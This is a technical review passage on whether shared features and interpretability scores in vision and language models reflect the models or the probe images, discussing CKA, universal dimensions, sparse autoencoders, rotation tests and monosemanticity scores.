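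Untrained networks' agreement with each other was almost unrelated to how well they predicted the macaque recordings ($r$ = 0.06), but it correlated with how well they predicted human choices ($r$ = 0.67). Although trained models predicted both far more accurately, the link between universality and human choices may come partly from the images and architectures, while the link with the macaque recordings seems to require training.

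Mahner and colleagues recommend testing complex scenes and pictures with little relevance to people, because their models mostly perform tasks that people find useful and their images show everyday objects. They also note that their method may miss features that describe an image at several levels of abstraction, or that share directions in the activation space with other features. Some model-specific dimensions could therefore look more orderly with another method.

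### Do similar models stay similar on other datasets?

Replacing one set of object photographs with another is a fairly mild change. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) covered a wider range of images, comparing 64 vision models on 23 datasets that included flowers, pets, textures, aircraft and medical images. It tested whether two models with similar representations on one dataset also have similar representations on another, but did not look for individual concepts.

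For each dataset, they computed CKA for every pair of models, giving 2,016 scores. They then correlated these scores between every two datasets. If three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on pets and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on flowers, the correlation is 1, even though every pair is less similar on flowers. The correlation therefore reflects whether the pattern of similarities is similar across datasets, regardless of their overall level.

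The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The researchers describe the order of the similarities as largely consistent, yet conclude that similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another". The two statements are compatible if the second refers to the actual scores. If we know that two models score 0.7 on ImageNet, we can say little about their exact score on flowers, but we can better guess whether they will be more alike than another pair.

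Wide models tend to get higher CKA scores on every dataset, which may account for some of the consistency. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Ciernik and colleagues found similar trends with other similarity measures.

Consistency was highest between datasets that show many kinds of natural objects. It was much lower with the aircraft dataset and two medical datasets, which show diseased retinas and tissue samples. We would therefore expect model comparisons to survive a switch from THINGS to ObjectNet. The correlation of 0.81 gives little reason to expect the same result on medical scans.

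Photographs from Pascal gave unusual results in comparisons between caption-trained models and supervised classifiers. The researchers suspect this is because the version they used consists of objects cropped out of their scenes. A concept that two models appear to share in whole photographs could depend partly on the objects' surroundings.

How the models learned also made a difference:

- **Self-supervised models**, which learn without labels or captions, had the most consistent similarities across datasets.
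- **Models trained with captions** were the most alike on individual datasets.
- **Supervised classifiers** were the least consistent, especially in comparisons with caption-trained models.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training with labels or captions fits a model's features to particular categories, so the features carry over less well to images without those categories. They also say the difference could come from the layer they used for self-supervised models, which may be further from the model's final task and therefore more general. The models' training data also differed. For example, none of the caption-trained models had learned from ImageNet, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data.

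The choice of dataset also affected the evidence that better models become more alike. On datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy usually had similar activations. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different activations. The researchers suggest that varied photographs offer more clues, so models can succeed in more ways.

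### Shared dimensions in photographs of scenes

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for shared dimensions with a different method and different images. Their photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. They used 72,128 of them to find the principal components of each network layer, which are the independent directions along which its activations vary. They then used 872 other COCO images to test whether other networks could predict each component:

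$$\text{universality}_d = \text{median}(r_{d,1}, r_{d,2}, \ldots, r_{d,m})$$

Here $r_{d,m}$ is the correlation, on held-out images, between component $d$ and its best linear prediction from network $m$.

The study covered more than 200,000 components from three groups of trained networks, which varied in their random starting values, architectures or training tasks. In all three groups, most components had scores near 0 and only a small share were close to 1. The universal ones appeared in late layers as well as early ones. Brain scans of people looking at the same 872 pictures also predicted these components best. A network reduced to fewer than ten of its most universal components remained almost as similar to the brain as the full network.

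As in the study of 162 models, untrained networks shared some dimensions. Chen and Bonner attribute these to the statistics of the images. The dimensions shared by trained networks matched the brain much better than those shared by untrained ones, so training again seems to change which dimensions are shared.

The large number of components near 0 is harder to interpret, because a feature needs enough suitable images to appear predictable. If a concept occurs in 0.5% of images, only about four of the 872 test images show it. A regression would then have almost nothing to learn from, even if every network had a feature for the concept. A feature that COCO images rarely activate would also explain little of the variation in a layer and end up among the minor components. "Idiosyncratic" here can therefore mean either that other networks lack a feature or that these images were not enough to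 find it in those networks.

The two studies agree on some concepts. In the preprint of *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024), a map of images based on the 100 most universal late-layer dimensions has clusters for animals, food and sports. Mahner and colleagues also found dimensions for animals and food using THINGS. This is probably the best evidence here that some broad concepts survive a change of images, since the method changed as well. The evidence is still indirect, because the studies used different sets of networks and nobody matched the food dimension in one with the food dimension in the other. The studies are also not fully independent, since Bonner is an author of both.

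Some methods would be easier than others to test on new kinds of images. Chen and Bonner's regressions can run on any image, so researchers could fit them on COCO and test them on drawings, satellite images or medical scans without finding the components again. If a prediction that works on COCO fails on drawings, the two networks were probably both responding to something that accompanies the concept only in photographs.

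### Shared units and shared features

Other methods look for single units that recur across models. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares classifiers and other vision models with a GAN, a network that generates images. The GAN also generates the 1,600 images in the probe dataset, so the method can compare the units active while the GAN generates an image with the units that respond to that image in another model. The method keeps a pair of units if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours. A concept counts as shared if the same GAN unit has such a partner in every model.

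The method therefore depends on what the GAN can generate. If the GAN can't generate bicycles, the method can't find a bicycle unit, even if all the other models have one. If it always generates faces from the front, a unit for faces and a unit for symmetry might appear to match.

*Rosetta Neurons* includes some evidence from images that its GAN did not generate. The matched units helped the GAN reconstruct sketches and cartoons, which suggests that at least some of the units respond sensibly to unfamiliar styles. But a good reconstruction needs only some of the matches to hold, so this result doesn't show how many would survive if researchers repeated the matching with sketches.

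More recently, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applied the idea to models of different sizes. For four pairs of an image generator and a caption-trained model, it shows the pictures that most activate the matched units. These pictures help people see what a pair has in common, but they are weak evidence that the match is general. Units paired because they respond alike will tend to have similar top images if those images come from the same source.

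*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one sparse autoencoder for several models at once. The autoencoder turns activations into a common set of concepts, then reconstructs every model's activations using a separate decoder for each model. A concept is shared if it helps to reconstruct more than one model's activations. According to the researchers' summary, the method also finds features unique to specific models.

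Both kinds of result depend on the training images, because learning a feature that none of them activate would not reduce the autoencoder's training loss. A feature may also look unique to one model because the same concept exists in another model but rarely activates on those images.

Once trained, however, the autoencoder can process images outside its training set. Researchers could take a feature that seems to represent stripes in photographs of clothing and test it on photographs of zebras and road markings, and on drawings. If the feature still helps to reconstruct both models' activations on these images, the models probably share something close to "striped". If it helps only on clothing, they may instead share a feature for patterned fabric.

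## Do coherence scores measure the model or the pictures?

Mahner and colleagues found that people could interpret widely shared dimensions more easily than model-specific ones. Such judgments depend on the photographs people see as well as on the model. Researchers usually obtain a coherence score, which measures how well the images that most activate a feature fit one idea, in three steps:

1. Run the model on a probe dataset and record how strongly each image activates the feature.
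2. Keep the most activating images, usually between ten and a few dozen.
3. Ask people, or a model that compares images, whether these images show one idea.

The third step can also be a prediction test. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants saw 18 images that strongly activate a unit, then chose between two options to test whether they could predict its responses. Thirty people judged each unit. The unit's score was the share of correct answers, so guessing would give about 50%.

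### A curve unit that looks like a plate unit

Suppose a unit responds to long, smooth curves, and we probe it with equal numbers of photographs of plates, knives, forks, chopsticks and square trays. The four images that activate it most all show plates, because nothing else in the set has such long curves. A judging model gives a pair of images a similarity of 0.8 if they show the same kind of object and 0.2 if they don't. All six pairs among the top four images score 0.8, so the unit appears to detect only plates.

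Now we add photographs of wheels, arches and clocks. The top four images might become a wheel, an arch, a clock and a plate, and the average similarity falls to 0.2, although the unit hasn't changed. A real plate unit would still score 0.8, so we can tell the two units apart with the wider set.

The lower score is misleading too, because "curve" is a clear idea. A person might recognise it in the four pictures, but a judging model that groups images by object would miss it. If we had used only photographs of plates, every unit would score 0.8, including one that responded at random.

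A prediction test doesn't solve this if the new images also come from the tableware set. Someone who believes the unit detects plates will correctly predict its responses to knives and trays. Synthetic images, which *Scale Alone* also used as references, could help more. A program makes them by adjusting pixels until the unit responds strongly, so they don't depend on which photographs someone collected. They would probably show curves for this unit.

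### One neuron, several clear meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem in a language model. They ran BERT on sentences from four datasets and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated a neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

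Each list looks coherent on its own, so someone who used a single dataset would have had little reason to doubt the result. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

They also looked for patterns in the top sentences for random directions in the layer, and in sentences drawn at random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
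|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The last row shows that the annotators weren't simply finding patterns everywhere. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a coherent list is poor evidence that a particular neuron has a special role. The samples are small, with five to eight single-neuron sets per dataset.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main explanations, besides annotators' tendency to see patterns that aren't there. First, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction often come from one cluster and resemble each other. Second, the four datasets occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest cluster in a given direction can be about songs in one dataset and history in another.

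Some directions did keep part of their meaning across datasets. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose through five levels. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in each dataset, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, which chance alone would almost never produce. The words involved most often were very common, such as "can" and "is".

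Bolukbasi and colleagues left images to future work. The closest vision counterpart here is Ramaswamy and colleagues' swap of ADE20k for Pascal, where seven "pool table" units got seven different labels. But that experiment compared labels chosen by IoU, not people's judgments of whether the top images from each dataset showed one idea. Raters could judge the same units' top images from both datasets without knowing the source. If they found billiard tables in one grid and television screens in the other, and rated both grids as coherent, that would show the same illusion in a vision model.

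### Coherent features in random networks

Heap and colleagues tested language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that features of networks with random weights often scored about as well as features of trained networks. If coherence came only from learning, the random networks' features should have scored badly. The researchers sampled 100 features from each sparse autoencoder and had a larger language model write an explanation of each one. Using only that explanation, the larger model then had to identify which words in new examples activated the feature.

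In one control, the researchers kept the trained model but replaced each word's input with new random numbers every time the word occurred. This control scored near chance, so the test can detect meaningless features. Passing the test apparently depends more on consistent inputs than on training. In the smallest models, though, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained models from the random ones with another measurement, which was how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The random networks' features seem to be coherent because many respond to a single word, a pattern that is easy to explain and requires no learning.

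An untrained vision network could probably do something similar with colour. Hermann and Lampinen showed that probes can read colour from untrained networks, so one of their features might have skies and swimming pools as its top images. People would see "blue" in them and rate the feature as coherent. The score would be correct, but it would not show what training had added.

Training clearly makes a difference for objects. Zhou and colleagues list an untrained AlexNet among their models but give no score for it in their text. However, they applied Network Dissection to AlexNet at many points during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. Broden's images and labels stayed the same throughout, so the dataset can't explain why the detectors appeared then.

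Two units in that experiment detected roads before they came to detect cars and airplanes, so training can change a unit's label. Which label it gets may still depend partly on the pictures, since cars are usually on roads and airplanes on runways. A unit halfway between "road" and "car" would get whichever label fit slightly better on Broden.

### Rotating the units

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues keeps the images, the labels and the information in the network fixed. It starts with the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. If $a$ is the list of their activations at one position in an image, the researchers replace it with

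$$r = Qa$$

where $Q$ is a random rotation. Each number in $r$ is a weighted sum of all 256 original activations. Nothing is lost, because the reverse rotation recovers $a$ exactly. But if one original unit responded to dogs and another to lamps, a rotated unit responds a little to both, and to many other things.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors, and rotation also reduced the number in AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on another set of scenes. The rotation didn't make the layer less useful. When the researchers retrained the later layers, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it.

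The drop in matched concepts after rotation is strong evidence that the score depends on the model. If the pictures and labels alone produced detectors, the rotated units should have matched about as many concepts as the original ones. The layer's original units must have been unusually well aligned with Broden's concepts.

The detected concepts may still depend on the images. If we ran the same test on the tableware photographs, the number of detectors would probably fall too, because each rotated unit would mix responses to plates, knives and forks. But the curve unit would still have the wrong name before the rotation. The test shows that individual units fit the labels better than random mixtures do, but that better fit can result from which objects happen to be in the pictures.

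The rotation test also differs from looking at a unit's top images because it scores the unit over the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated unit whose top images look like a consistent set of heads, although its IoU is lower than that of the best original head detector. A few extreme examples can fit one idea even when the rest of the responses don't, which may partly explain why the top sentences for random directions in BERT looked as coherent as those for neurons.

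### Why the axes matter in some networks

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, suggest a reason for the result. Many networks apply a function called ReLU after each step, which sets negative activations to zero and leaves the others unchanged. It does this separately for each unit, so it matters which directions the units represent. Godfrey and colleagues worked out which transformations $A$ can be moved from before the ReLU to after it:

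$$\text{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\text{ReLU}(x)$$

This holds for every input $x$ only if the invertible $A$ just reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. A general rotation changes which activations become zero, so the next layer can't simply undo it. Without a ReLU, the next layer can undo any rotation, so the units have no special status in this sense.

The rotation test was repeated on three networks trained on ImageNet. The share of units that matched a concept fell in an ordinary ResNet-50, stayed about the same in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and rose in a ConvNeXt, which also lacks that ReLU.

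The two networks without the ReLU started with far fewer matching units, so their counts had less room to fall. This may partly explain the second result, but not the rise in ConvNeXt. A low number of detectors in ConvNeXt therefore doesn't show that it has learned few concepts, since the concepts may lie along directions that no single unit represents. This might also help explain why ConvNeXt's labels changed so often in Yan and colleagues' resampling experiment. If no concept fits a unit well, several will fit it about equally badly, and a few different images can change which one scores highest.

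### What people recognise

People's judgments also vary between layers when the images come from the same source. Zhou and colleagues had people describe the image patches that most activated AlexNet's units. The share of units with an accepted description fell from 59% in the first layer to 49% in the second, then rose steadily to 76% in the fifth.

The model likely contributes to the rise, but the patches people saw may also contribute. A unit in a later layer responds to a larger part of the picture, so its patches usually show more context. A patch showing a whole lamp is easier to name than one showing only an edge of its shade.

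The ratings also show that a coherent unit can get a bad label. In the fifth layer, a second group of raters accepted the human description for 96% of the texture units but Network Dissection's label for only 39%. For object units, the figures were 90% and 75%. (This comparison favours the human descriptions somewhat, because it includes only units whose description had already passed a check.)

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares whole models in this way, using 13,400 responses from 377 people to sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. In one task, people predicted where in a new image a feature would be active, and in the other they described what the feature represents. The two tasks gave similar rankings of the models. Four foundation models, including CLIP and DINOv2, scored below supervised models of the same size, and the scores didn't correlate with performance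 on any benchmark tested.

The results of two different tasks agree, so the ranking is less likely to depend on how the researchers phrased one question. It could still depend on the choice of images. Supervised classifiers learn to separate a fixed list of classes, so photographs of those classes could make the classifiers' features look cleaner than those of a model trained on more varied pictures. Repeating the comparison with street scenes, drawings and medical scans would help test this. If the ranking held, the choice of images would be unlikely to explain it.

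### Scores without human raters

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers have developed automatic replacements. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the machine interpretability score, which predicts how interpretable people would find each unit of a vision model. Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* reports that the score reproduces an earlier ranking of models based on human judgments. This is good evidence that the score can replace human raters, but if the raters misjudged units because of the images they saw, a score that agrees with them would be wrong in the same way.

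Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, use a monosemanticity score that includes every probe image and doesn't depend on choosing a number of top ones. A monosemantic feature is one with a single meaning. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with the most weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly:

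$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the lowest value in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. The similarity $s_{nm}$ comes from a judging model, usually DINOv2. Suppose two pictures of parrots have activations of 1 and a picture of a ruler has 0.1. If the similarity is 0.8 between the parrots and 0.2 between a parrot and the ruler, the score is 0.84/1.2, or 0.70. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but its description of a weighted average and its reported scores of 1.00 only make sense with division by the total weight.)

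The researchers trained the autoencoders on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. The table gives average scores for the last layer, using an autoencoder with four times as many features as the layer has neurons.

| Judging model | CLIP's original neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| A smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Changing the judge raises the original neurons' score from almost 0 to almost 0.5. These neurons are active to some degree on nearly every image, so the formula gives most pairs of images a similar weight, and the score is probably close to the average similarity between two random ImageNet photographs. The score therefore penalises neurons for being widely active. A neuron whose top 16 images all showed parrots could score about 0.01 if it was moderately active on everything else.

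Correcting for chance, as with probe accuracy, removes much of the difference between the judges. If we take the original neurons' average as the chance level, the features score 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP, so the autoencoder's advantage looks similar with either judge. Pach and colleagues don't use this correction. It would also help when comparing scores from different image sets, since a set of similar photographs raises every score.

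The correction wouldn't solve the problem with the curve unit. With five equally common kinds of tableware, two random photographs have an average similarity of 0.32, so the unit's raw score of 0.8 becomes about 0.71. The unit still looks very coherent because the photographs include no wheels, and rescaling the score can't change that.

The best scores also need caution. With 64 times as many features as neurons, the best feature in the last layer scored 1.00, but the average was 0.13. A feature active on only two nearly identical photographs would score about 1, so a perfect score may reflect how few images activate the feature. The worst feature's score also fell, to about -0.1, as we would expect if some features were active on a few unrelated images.

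A user study supports the score as a substitute for human judgment. People compared 1,000 pairs of grids, each showing the 16 top images for one neuron or feature, and chose the grid that looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three people agreed with the DINOv2 score 56% of the time when the two grids' scores were less than 0.1 apart, and over 90% of the time when they were more than 0.5 apart. Agreement was similar when the score used CLIP instead of DINOv2. But all the grids came from ImageNet, so the study tested the model used for scoring and not the choice of images.

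Pach and colleagues also used iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, but they trained a new autoencoder on it. Since the features changed along with the images, their results don't show whether a feature that looks coherent on ImageNet would stay coherent elsewhere. To find out, researchers could keep the ImageNet features fixed, run them on scenes or drawings, and compare the scores and the top images. A feature could score 0.8 on both sets even if its top images showed plates in one and wheels in the other.

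Changing a feature's activation is a different kind of check. The researchers inserted an autoencoder into LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images, and gave the chatbot a blank white picture. When they raised the activation of a feature whose top images showed pencils, the love poem LLaVA was writing turned into one about pencils. In a test of 1,000 features, they asked LLaVA to describe the white picture in one word. Raising a feature's activation increased the similarity between that word and the feature's top images from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of an image and a class name averaged 0.185, and correct pairs averaged 0.283.

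The top images are therefore some evidence of what many of these features do in the model, even when the object they show is not in the picture. The same test could expose a misnamed feature. If raising the supposed plate feature made LLaVA write about wheels and arches, we would learn that the feature represents more than plates without adding wheels and arches to the probe dataset.
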